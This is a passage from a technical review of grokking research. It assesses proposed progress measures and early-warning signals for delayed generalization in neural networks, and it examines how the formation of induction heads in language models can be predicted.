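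They measured $\kappa$ and $V_\star$ at one combination of settings and kept them fixed. On 26 runs with other settings, whose delays varied by a factor of 41, the predictions were off by 17.7 percent on average. Of the signals discussed so far, $V_{\text{mem}}$ comes closest to predicting the jump, since it is available as soon as the network has memorized its data. The error is about the same as the normal variation between runs with identical settings, roughly 20 percent, so the formula predicts how a change of settings alters the delay, but probably not which of several identical setups will generalize first.

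Truong and colleagues also intervened at the moment of memorization, either freezing the total size of the weights or removing weight decay. None of the six altered networks grokked, while all three unaltered ones did. But both changes also limited how much the weights changed direction, to about 12 degrees compared with about 47 degrees in networks that grokked. The result therefore cannot show that weight size by itself controls the jump.

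The parity-match runs are evidence that the total size of the weights does not always give an early signal of the jump. It stayed within about 4 percent of its starting value during the plateau, while the ordered response to weight decay emerged, and began a sustained fall only around the time test loss did.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, address the easier question of whether a run will generalize at all. They want to save computing time by abandoning hopeless runs early. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on permutations, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how much the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps by filtering out the slow trend in the loss curve and taking the variance of what remained. In one of their runs the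 network memorized its data in under 300 steps and generalized after about 7,000, so the warning would come long before generalization.

The evidence that early oscillations predict grokking is mostly visual. On a grid of learning rates and weight decays, the combinations with strong early oscillations look similar to those with high final accuracy. Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge that large learning rates increase oscillations without producing grokking.

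Learning rate and weight decay also confound the comparison. They affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalizing, so the oscillations might indicate only the run's settings, which the experimenter already knows. A stronger test would check whether oscillations distinguish runs that have the same settings but different outcomes.

Their work raises a practical problem for all such tests, because a run that has not generalized yet may still do so later. They therefore fit a curve for the generalization step $t$ as a function of the share $r$ of the table used for training, $t = ar^{-\gamma} + b$, and count a run as a failure if it has not generalized by 1,000 steps after the fitted time.

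### Signals in networks that never generalize

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, found a way to prevent grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 97 on half of the addition table, a setup that normally groks. Then they kept the number of training pairs the same and changed only the split between training and test pairs, so that $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ always fell on the same side. With this split, test accuracy stayed low for all ten seeds.

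Two proposed indicators of grokking appeared anyway, so neither is sufficient for grokking. The training loss still had the sudden spikes known as slingshots, which some researchers had linked closely to grokking. Some frequencies in the neuron-to-logit map were also stronger than others, though the map was much less concentrated than in a network that had grokked.

The second result is weaker evidence against restricted and excluded loss than it may seem, because Tian and colleagues measured how concentrated the frequencies in the weights are, as the Gini coefficient does. Slight concentration also differs from strong concentration. The first small rise in such a measure is not reliable evidence that a circuit has started to form, since the same rise can occur in a network that never completes one.

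Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that most earlier measures are indirect ways of tracking how evenly the network arranges its input symbols. They propose measuring this directly with the average distance between the embeddings of neighboring numbers,

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert \phi(i+1) - \phi(i)\rVert,$$

where $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of $i$, $p$ is the modulus and $\phi(p)$ is the same as $\phi(0)$. It is cheap and needs no test answers. In their networks, at four moduli between 47 and 379, it moves together with the test loss. That makes it a convenient substitute for test loss, but it has no lead, and their formal definition of a progress measure does not require one.

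The distance may not measure evenness very well either. One of the key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network is 52 modulo 113, which puts neighboring numbers 166 degrees apart on a circle, almost on opposite sides. A perfectly regular arrangement can therefore have a large distance between neighbors. Weight decay also shrinks the embedding and all its distances, which probably accounts for part of the fall.

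Gu and colleagues also show that a signal of this kind does not predict how high accuracy will rise. They withheld a square block of the addition table from training and drew the training set from 30 percent of the rest. The best test accuracy was 99 percent with a block about 30 numbers wide and 57 percent with one about 60 wide. When they added layers to the transformer, test accuracy fluctuated widely while the distance kept falling.

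### Scoring a signal as a forecast

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that earlier work proposed warning signals without scoring them as forecasts. In Howe's protocol, a forecaster receives a run's record up to the current step and may raise one alarm. The lead is the number of steps between the alarm and the jump. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that never generalize but still trigger an alarm. Howe chooses all thresholds on one set of runs, allowing at most 5 percent false alarms, and scores the forecaster on other runs. Lead and ranking accuracy have to be reported together, since a rule that only detects the jump as it happens can rank the runs perfectly with almost no lead.

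Howe applied this to 466 grokking runs, on modular arithmetic and on images of handwritten digits. A forecaster that combined several signals predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead on runs it had not seen, about 60 percent of the delay. On another set of new runs, for which Howe had preregistered the predictions, the median lead was 18,000 steps. So prediction is possible when the new runs resemble the old ones.

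Forecasting the jump is much harder when interventions have changed its timing. Howe tested forecasters on digit-recognition runs altered in this way, for example by holding weight size fixed. A forecaster based on weight size had a median lead of zero, because these networks generalized at weight sizes where ordinary networks never do. The combined forecaster also failed, because the interventions disturbed the signals that had suppressed its false alarms. A probe of the networks' internal features alone kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it is prone to false alarms when the test includes failed runs that resemble successful ones.

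Every forecaster failed on one set of arithmetic tasks because of unsuccessful runs like these. Some networks formed the expected structure but did not generalize, and their signals were stronger than the pre-jump signals of networks that did. Another probe appeared to predict the jump 34,200 steps in advance, but it failed when Howe repeated the test on new runs. It had mostly been detecting which runs had received an intervention.

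The number of failed runs also limits how precisely a study can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests its detector on fresh seeds, with 5 runs that grok and 12 that do not, and reports lead times together with false-alarm rates. Even a detector with no false alarms in 12 failed runs could have a true rate of up to about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 failed runs without a false alarm, more than most grokking studies have trained.

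### Changing the circuit itself

A measure that passes these tests predicts the jump, but it may still be a side effect of whatever causes the jump. Only an intervention can settle that. The interventions described so far changed weight decay or the total size of the weights, and both changes affect the memorizing and generalizing circuits together.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it both strengthens and suppresses the process behind its signal. It retrains networks from the same starting weights, either adding a push or noise to increase the signal or removing the part of each update that lies outside a small set of main directions. In earlier experiments that it builds on, removing that part prevented grokking, while increasing the curvature had no effect. This is evidence that the network needs to move outside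 the main directions to grok, but it concerns the path of training rather than an identified circuit.

Jeong and colleagues came closest to intervening on the circuit when they sped up grokking by confining the embedding to one subspace, as described earlier. Their experiment changed the network from the first step, so it does not show whether a partly formed circuit at, say, epoch 5,000 determines how much longer the network will take to generalize. Confining the embedding also leaves less room for memorized answers, which could speed up generalization by itself.

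None of these studies altered the generalizing circuit partway through a run and then let training continue. This experiment is feasible for modular addition because a run's key frequencies are known once it has finished. One could return to a checkpoint at epoch 5,000 and make three copies, halving the embedding's waves at the key frequencies in the first, removing the same total amount of weight from waves at other frequencies in the second, and strengthening the key waves in the third. If restricted loss measures something that causes the jump, the first copy should generalize later than the second and the third should generalize earlier, by amounts that grow with the change in restricted loss. The rerun would have to reproduce the original key frequencies, which even identical settings do not guarantee, so each altered copy would need an unaltered one for comparison and several repetitions.

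## Can a measure be built when the algorithm is unknown?

The experiment just proposed requires knowing the key frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded loss require knowing the whole algorithm. For most tasks, nobody knows either. Several groups have therefore proposed task-agnostic measures, which don't require knowing the algorithm.

These proposals differ in how much someone must know to compute them. Some require only a basis in which the solution looks simple, others only the correct answers (the labels), and others only the network's weights or activations (the outputs of its neurons). A measure that requires less knowledge can be used on more tasks, but a change in it reveals less about what the network has learned.

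### Measures that need only the basis

A basis is a set of building blocks for describing a network's weights, such as the sine and cosine waves of the Fourier transform. An analyst who knows the basis can measure how far the weights have concentrated on a few blocks without knowing how the network combines them. The Gini coefficient and the frequency density of Furuta and colleagues both do this, as does the inverse participation ratio. For a neuron, this ratio is the sum of the squared shares of its waves, where a wave's share is its squared size divided by the sum of all the squared sizes. A neuron with a single wave scores 1, and one with $n$ equally strong waves scores $1/n$.

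In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), this ratio averaged 0.43 in a network that grokked modular addition and 0.53 in one that learned it steadily. A neuron with two equally strong waves would score 0.5, so the two networks ended with similarly concentrated neurons. The ratio describes the solution a network reaches, but is little help in determining whether the network reached it after a delay.

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found a related measure in kernel machines, which are not neural networks. A kernel machine predicts the output for a new input by comparing it with every training input and weighting the known answers by similarity. It is fitted by solving a set of linear equations, without gradient descent, and it matches the training data exactly.

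An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed notion of similarity. Mallinar and colleagues let it change by repeating three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data.
2. Measure how strongly its outputs react to each part of the input, averaged over the training inputs. This gives a feature matrix $M$, the square root of the average of $J_j J_j^\top$, where $J_j$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to training input $j$.
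3. Redefine the similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ as $(x^\top M x')^2$, and start again.

These models grokked arithmetic modulo 61. Training loss was zero at every iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed constant for about eight iterations, and then accuracy rose sharply to 100 percent. The loss on the correct answer alone was just as flat, so averaging over the 61 outputs did not hide any progress.

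The feature matrix changed from the start. Its off-diagonal blocks, which link the first number to the second, gradually became striped, with constant values along each diagonal. Circulant deviation measures how far the diagonals are from being constant. It improved almost linearly while test loss stayed flat.

A short calculation shows why stripes help with addition. Let $c(d)$ be the value on diagonal $d$, and ignore the blocks that compare a number with another in the same position. The similarity between the pairs $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ is then

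$$\bigl(c(a'-b) + c(a-b')\bigr)^2.$$

If the two pairs have the same sum, then $a'-b = a-b'$, so both terms come from the same diagonal and reinforce each other. Suppose the values $c(d)$ are random with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The similarity averages $4\sigma^2$ for pairs with the same sum and about $2\sigma^2$ for other pairs. Each training pair therefore counts about twice as much toward unseen pairs with the same answer. This fits Mallinar and colleagues' finding that kernel machines with random striped features learn modular arithmetic easily. They also found that transforming the inputs with random striped matrices made neural networks learn much faster, which is good evidence that the stripes help cause generalization.

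Circulant deviation still requires some knowledge of the task. For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only after the numbers are reordered by discrete logarithm, as with Sivasankar's synchronization score. Mallinar and colleagues' second measure avoids this by comparing the current feature matrix with the finished model's. But it can only be computed after training ends, and even a model that never generalizes ends up resembling its own final state.

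The kernel results also limit what a universal measure could track. The kernel models grok without weight decay or any change in training loss, so no measure based on either can explain grokking in general.

### Measures that need only the labels

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues split a network at its last layer. Everything before that layer, the encoder, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its representation. The last layer, the readout, multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits, so $f(x) = W\phi(x)$. A network can fail on test inputs because its representation is poor or because its readout uses a good one badly. To separate these cases, the paper groups the representations by correct answer and measures the groups.

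Their main measure of the representation is the critical dimension. Take two groups, project them onto a random subspace with $k$ dimensions, and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. If $q(k)$ is the probability that it does and $N$ is the full number of dimensions, then

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - q(k)\bigr).$$

If the groups are always separable in 20 or more dimensions and never in fewer, the critical dimension is 19. A low value means the groups differ in many directions, so even a poorly chosen readout can separate them.

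Two more measures concern the readout. One is a linear probe, a new readout trained on the frozen representation, like the train-only refit described earlier. If the probe does much better than the network, the network's own readout is limiting its performance. The other is an alignment score, which is high when inputs with the same answer have similar representations and inputs with different answers do not. Under idealized assumptions, the score is proportional to how fast the loss would initially fall if one trained a new readout from zero.

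Chou and colleagues tested these measures on modular addition, permutations of five objects and sparse parity, using both a multilayer perceptron (a network without attention) and a transformer for each task. They also tested them on a multilayer perceptron that classifies handwritten digits and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with some labels deliberately wrong.

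On the three algorithmic tasks, the critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Roughly 20 to 80 percent of the fall measured on training inputs, and 5 to 50 percent of the fall measured on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. Both ranges include the period in which the network was still fitting its training data. Memorizing can also separate training inputs by answer, so the test range is better evidence of hidden progress, though its lower end is very little evidence.

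The readout's alignment score, meanwhile, was higher on training inputs than on test inputs. This gap was largest around the time training accuracy reached 100 percent, and it closed as the network generalized. The gap was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok.

The digit network gave a different result. It reproduces an experiment from *Omnigrok*, in which enlarged starting weights and only 1,000 training images delay generalization. Before test accuracy rose, the linear probe got worse and the critical dimension increased, so training was damaging the representation. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delay came from the training recipe rather than from slow progress toward a good solution. The pattern disappeared with ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, but because both changed at once, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

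They concede that their measures are harder to interpret than restricted loss or the measures for parity and permutations, and call this "a natural cost of universality". A falling critical dimension shows that a network is separating the possible sums more cleanly, but not whether it does so with the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or something else.

They also compute finer geometric measures, which suggest that multilayer perceptrons and transformers improve their representations in different ways. One of these, axis alignment, measures whether different groups spread out in parallel directions. The main text first says that higher axis alignment makes groups easier to separate, but the appendix says the opposite, so the geometric explanation is hard to rely on.

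### Measures that need only activations

Spectral entropy measures how many directions a network's activations use. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues compute it from the last hidden layer's activations on 512 training inputs. They subtract the average activation, calculate the covariance matrix and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, which are the variances along $d$ perpendicular directions. With $p_k = \lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$, the entropy is

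$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\log p_k}{\log d}.$$

The entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary along only one. If $r$ of the $d$ directions share the variance equally, it is $\log r/\log d$. For a layer with 128 dimensions, an entropy of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 directions with equal variance, and 0.61 to about 19. Five key frequencies require ten directions, which would give 0.47.

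Ten one-layer transformers were trained to add modulo 97 on 20 percent of the pairs. Entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 when the networks generalized, at step 14,360 on average. The detector fires when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. It fired before generalization in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average.

In five further runs, they compared entropy with Fourier alignment, which measures how closely the main directions of the activations follow waves in $a+b$. The correlation between the two averaged −0.82 before generalization. This suggests that spectral entropy detects the formation of Fourier structure without using the Fourier basis, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the correlation implies. Entropy fell steadily and alignment rose steadily through the plateau, and any two steady trends correlate strongly.

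The critical threshold has problems too. Truong and colleagues write that entropy fell below 0.609 before generalization in every run. But 0.609 is the average entropy at generalization, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy was falling, a network that generalized at 0.654 did so before reaching the threshold. On permutations of five objects the average was 0.655, so each new task needs its own threshold, taken from runs that have already grokked. The detector also fired in time in only five of ten permutation runs.

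Truong and colleagues tested causation by replacing 10 percent of each input's activations with those of another input during training, which stops the entropy from collapsing. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. When they also kept the total weight size on its usual path, the delay was 8,304 steps. These results are evidence against weight size being the only cause. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate entropy, because mixing the activations of different inputs also changes the gradients and makes the task harder.

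In the most informative result, a multilayer perceptron trained to add modulo 41 lowered its entropy from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its Fourier alignment never exceeded 0.052. The activations had concentrated on a few directions, but not the ones that addition needs. Truong and colleagues attribute this failure to the architecture, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because other networks without attention have grokked modular addition, including those of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan.

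Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, look at how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information and synergistic if they carry information together that none of them carries alone. To find which dominates, they use the O-information of $n$ variables:

$$\Omega = (n-2)H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\bigr].$$

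$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, $Z$ is the whole set of variables, and $Z_{-j}$ is the set without variable $Z_j$. For three copies of one random bit, every entropy in the formula is 1, so $\Omega = 1$, which indicates redundancy. If the set is instead two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ, any two of them determine the third, so $H(Z)$ and each $H(Z_{-j})$ are 2 and each $H(Z_j)$ is 1. This gives $\Omega = 2 + 3(1-2) = -1$, which indicates synergy.

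Their network has 250 hidden neurons and adds modulo 97. Checking every subset of 250 neurons is impossible, so they sort the neurons into ten groups by similarity and search the 1,013 subsets of two or more groups for the lowest and highest values. Their entropy estimates rely on pairwise correlations. These correlations are all zero in the example with the third bit, so the method would miss the synergy there.

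With five seeds per setting, synergy peaked before grokking in the runs that grokked at weight decays of 0.1 and 2. Runs with weight decays of 10 and 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak predicts grokking, but say the idea needs testing on more models and with statistical tests.

The failed runs are a poor comparison because the networks could hardly retain anything they learned. At the learning rate of 0.03 used in these runs, AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.7 at each step when weight decay is 10, and by −0.5 when it is 50, before adding the gradient update. Almost any measure would distinguish networks trained this way from networks that grok. When Clauw and colleagues trained only the most synergistic neurons, the smaller network also grokked, but for the models with a clear synergy peak, the remaining neurons did not do much worse.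 The method has been tried on one task, and they list scaling to larger networks as a limitation.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measure the shape of the function a network computes. A network whose neurons output either their input or zero divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Their measure, local complexity, estimates how many region boundaries pass close to a given data point.

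To compute it, choose several random perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and step a small distance $r$ from the point $x$ both ways along each. Pass these corner points through the network and count the neurons whose input is positive for some corners and negative for others. For a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, this happens when

$$\lvert w\cdot x + b\rvert < r\max_i\lvert w\cdot v_i\rvert.$$

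Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number doesn't change the count, so it doesn't fall merely because weight decay shrinks the neuron. Computing the count doesn't require labels or a loss.

In Humayun and colleagues' runs, local complexity usually fell, rose and fell again. In a network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 images, the last fall began at about step 10,000. Around the same time, the network began to correctly classify adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. They saw similar behavior with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette (a small set of photographs) and a transformer trained on Shakespeare's text.

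In most of these experiments, resistance to adversarial examples develops late, but accuracy on ordinary test inputs rises much earlier, so the results do not show grokking as defined at the start. The exceptions include a transformer that learned modular addition, where region boundaries also moved away from the data during grokking, and a digit network with enlarged starting weights.

According to *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), the density of linear regions grows steadily with model size, which makes it a poor proxy for the complexity of a trained network. This matters less when comparing checkpoints of one network. Chou and colleagues object that the measure's settings need tuning for each architecture. Humayun and colleagues found that a large radius distorts the neighborhood as it passes through many layers, but they report similar curves for large and small radii.

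### Measures that need only the weights and training loss

The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom a network has to change its weights without raising its loss. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many weight settings give the same function. Suppose a network has reached weights $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

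$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of $w_1^2$, the allowed values of $w_1$ form an interval of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$. Each further weight that matters in this way adds another $1/2$, while a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. So $2\lambda$ is roughly the number of weights that a solution has to get right.

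Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network, so researchers sample it. Starting at $w^*$, they take noisy training steps that visit weight settings with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the training loss and $\beta$ is usually $1/\log n$. By the volume formula, the excess loss $\varepsilon$ then has a density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, whose mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Rearranging gives the estimate

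$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\bigl(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\bigr),$$

where $\langle L\rangle$ is the average loss during sampling. It uses the training labels through the loss, but no test data.

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) applied this to fully trained networks. In networks that generalized, the coefficient grew linearly with the modulus. In networks trained on a random table, which they could only memorize, it grew roughly with the square of the modulus, as the number of table entries does. This agrees with the efficiency account, in which memorizing becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows but generalizing does not. The coefficient also hardly depended on the number of key frequencies. At the largest modulus, networks with four to seven key frequencies had coefficients within about 10 percent of each other.

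Results during training are less clear. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the coefficient tracked test loss. But a commenter on their post could not tell from the curve where generalization began, because the coefficient started rising more steeply as training loss fell. Panickssery and Vaintrob also warn that estimates from half-trained networks are sensitive to the sampling settings, because the theory assumes that the network is at a minimum.

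Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, repeated this with more runs. They trained 100 networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to add modulo 53. While training accuracy stayed level, the average coefficient rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy rose. The average curvature of the loss surface, a simpler measure, followed nearly the same path until the networks had generalized. After that, the coefficient kept falling while the curvature rose. The coefficient therefore added little to curvature for timing the jump.

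In their theory, grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a high coefficient to a generalizing one with a low coefficient, but their formulas do not clearly give that order. With $p$ as the modulus and $K$ as the number of hidden neurons, the coefficient is at most $pK/2$ for the memorizing solution and $K(3p-1)/2$ for the generalizing one. For the networks above, these are 27,136 and 80,896. The two values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and the second includes them. Cullen and colleagues also note that a solution with fewer distinct neurons would have a lower coefficient. The support for the theory therefore comes mainly from the measured curves.

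The two studies also disagree about how the coefficient changes with network size. Cullen and colleagues found that its final value grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, while Panickssery and Vaintrob found only a slight increase when they more than tripled the number of weights. Until someone explains the difference, the coefficient's absolute value is of little use for comparing networks of different sizes.

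Another approach estimates how short a description of the weights could be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which no algorithm can compute in general. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, approximate it in three steps. They sort each layer's weights into four equally large classes by value, cut the resulting grid into blocks of four by four, and estimate the complexity of each distinct block from how often small, randomly chosen programs produce it. The total is

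$$K = \sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{distinct blocks } b}\bigl(C(b) + \log_2 n_b\bigr),$$

where $C(b)$ is the estimate for block $b$ and $n_b$ is how many times it occurs. A block that occurs 1,024 times adds only $C(b) + 10$, so repetition makes the total small. Sorting into equal classes means that shrinking all the weights of a layer by the same factor leaves the total unchanged.

A 48-layer transformer was trained on four arithmetic operations modulo 97. Its total measured complexity stayed high until about step 1,000, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 barely affected accuracy, which supports the claim that the network had become simpler. Test accuracy rose while complexity fell, so the drop is not clear evidence of an early signal of generalization.

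The method also depends on the order of the neurons in a layer, even though reordering them, together with their connections, leaves every answer unchanged. The order determines which weights share a block, so the measure can miss a regular pattern spread over distant neurons.

### Telling the right structure from the wrong one

A measure that uses only weights, activations or training labels cannot detect whether a network has found the right rule, because more than one rule may fit the training data. Suppose every training pair for addition modulo 113 has a sum below 113. Wrapping around at 113 and capping the sum at 112 are both simple rules, and they give the same answers on these pairs. A network that learned the capping rule would also simplify its weights and concentrate its activations, so only the correct answers to other pairs would reveal the mistake.

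Random training sets make such cases rare, which is one reason these measures follow test accuracy so well in grokking experiments. A simple rule that fits thousands of random examples is usually the right one. But the perceptron that lowered its entropy to 0.15 shows that a network can become simpler in some respect without learning a useful rule.

Test labels partly solve this problem. The critical dimension on test inputs falls only if the network gets better at separating those inputs by their correct answers, so learning structure that doesn't help with the task won't lower it. It can still fall before test accuracy rises. However, it can't identify the algorithm, and measuring it requires labeled examples like the inputs the network will later receive.

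Researchers have mostly checked their measures against algorithms they already knew. Truong and colleagues showed that low entropy goes with Fourier structure by measuring the Fourier structure. Mallinar and colleagues recognized the stripes because earlier work had established how networks add. These checks are sensible, but they leave open how the measures behave on a task where the solution looks different. The studies covered these tasks:

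| Measure | Knowledge needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency density and coefficient ratio | Fourier basis | many operations modulo 97 |
| Circulant deviation | order of the inputs | four operations modulo 61 |
| Critical dimension | labels | addition, permutations, parity, digits, CIFAR-10 |
| Spectral entropy | none | three modular operations, permutations |
| O-information | none | addition modulo 97 |
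| Local complexity | none | digits, photographs, text, addition |
| Local learning coefficient | training loss | addition |
| Algorithmic complexity | none | four operations modulo 97 |

Three of these involve tasks without a known algorithm. Furuta and colleagues applied their frequency measures to polynomials modulo 97 for which they could not derive the exact method. This comes closest to a real test, although they chose the Fourier basis because it had worked for addition.

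The other two measures, local complexity and the critical dimension, have both been used on images. The researchers could compare each measure only with accuracy. To find out whether it had tracked the formation of a particular circuit, they would have had to work out how the image classifier reaches its answers and then go back through the checkpoints, which neither group did.

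## Has this been done in language models?

Nobody has yet traced the abilities of a full-size language model as closely as Nanda and colleagues traced modular addition. They expected this to be hard, because large models use many more circuits and analyzing even one small network took a lot of manual work. In an appendix, they describe three ways in which progress measures could still help:

1. **Full understanding.** Researchers learn how a large model produces much of its behavior, and use the parts of each mechanism as measures.
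2. **Partial understanding.** Researchers fully understand only small models, and use that knowledge to design measures for parts of a large model's behavior.
3. **No understanding.** Researchers rely on measures that nobody has to interpret, such as the output of automated analysis tools or task-agnostic measures developed on small networks.

Full understanding of language models is still out of reach. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The existing results come from the other two approaches. They can be judged against the modular addition work, where ablations confirmed the circuit, restricted loss fell before test loss, and each run had one clear jump to explain.

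### Induction heads

Induction heads, the earliest example of partial understanding, predate restricted and excluded loss. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the logit for "B". It usually works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position. This lets the induction head find the position after an earlier "A".

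*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better when it has more preceding text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in sequence, showed neither the increase nor induction heads.

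The causal evidence is strong for small models. Removing the induction heads from small models without neuron layers removed almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the one before it, which let a single layer do the previous-token head's job too. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Changing how the circuit formed therefore also changed when the jump in in-context learning occurred.

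For large models, the evidence is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models and examined them at only 15 points in training. They also point out that another change, such as learning to combine layers in general, could have produced both the induction heads and the better predictions.

Induction scores are a poor early signal because they jump together with the behavior they explain. They can also miss what a model does before the jump. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied two-layer transformers that learn to pick the right label from examples in their input. It reports that cutting the direct connection from first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. However, the same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that those heads had been helping to reduce the loss.

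A circuit can also form suddenly without grokking, when there is no memorized solution for it to replace. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without neuron layers to continue repeated sequences. With fresh sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped suddenly and together as induction heads formed. When they limited training to 512 examples, the network memorized first and generalized later.

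Nanda and colleagues' explanation for the sudden drop resembles the sparse parity calculation near the start. In random sequences, a previous-token head and an induction head are useless without each other, so the gradient to improve either one is weak while the other is rough. As one improves, the gradient on the other grows, and both improve faster. They suspect that training starts from rough components that happen to work together slightly.

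### Predicting when induction heads form

Two later studies predict the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends mainly on two training settings. If $B$ is the number of passages in each batch and $C$ is their length in tokens, the number of updates before induction heads emerge is about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

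Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 percent, and doubling the passage length cuts it by about 35 percent. Both changes increase the total number of tokens needed. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

This formula gives a forecast before training starts, without measuring anything inside the network. But the forecast is the same for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why one run is earlier than another.

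Howe examined that variation in the other half of the study that produced the grokking forecasts described earlier. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language and tracked the previous-token head, which forms before the induction head. An alarm went off when the head's score reached 0.10. The ability to copy repeated sequences appeared a median of 975 steps later, or about 15 percent of the run. Across runs, the order of the alarms and the order in which copying appeared had a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

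Howe then fixed the rule, including a 300-step interval for the forecast, and tested it once on new runs. The interval contained the jump in all 10 runs with a wider model and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. In a further experiment, halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump, so the gap had been constant only because of the original settings. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84 percent of the time to the jump, so multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 gives a better forecast. With this change, the interval contained the jump in all five runs at a new learning rate.

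False alarms depend on the training data. Howe trained ten networks on text without repetition, where induction doesn't help, and the alarm never went off. In another artificial language, knowing the previous token was useful by itself. Previous-token heads formed even in networks that couldn't learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten. Requiring an early sign of copying behavior at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms. A previous-token head is only one part of the induction circuit, so its presence doesn't guarantee that the rest will form.

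Previous-token heads also form before induction in public language models. Howe examined checkpoints from five models with 70 to 410 million parameters in Pythia, a family released for research on training. After 1.07 billion tokens, one model had a previous-token score of 0.37 and an induction score of 0.019. By the next checkpoint, its induction score was 0.93. Two generations of OLMo models also formed previous-token heads before they could copy. These models can't be used to test the forecast for individual runs, because each configuration was trained only once and the induction score jumped at the same token count in all five Pythia models.

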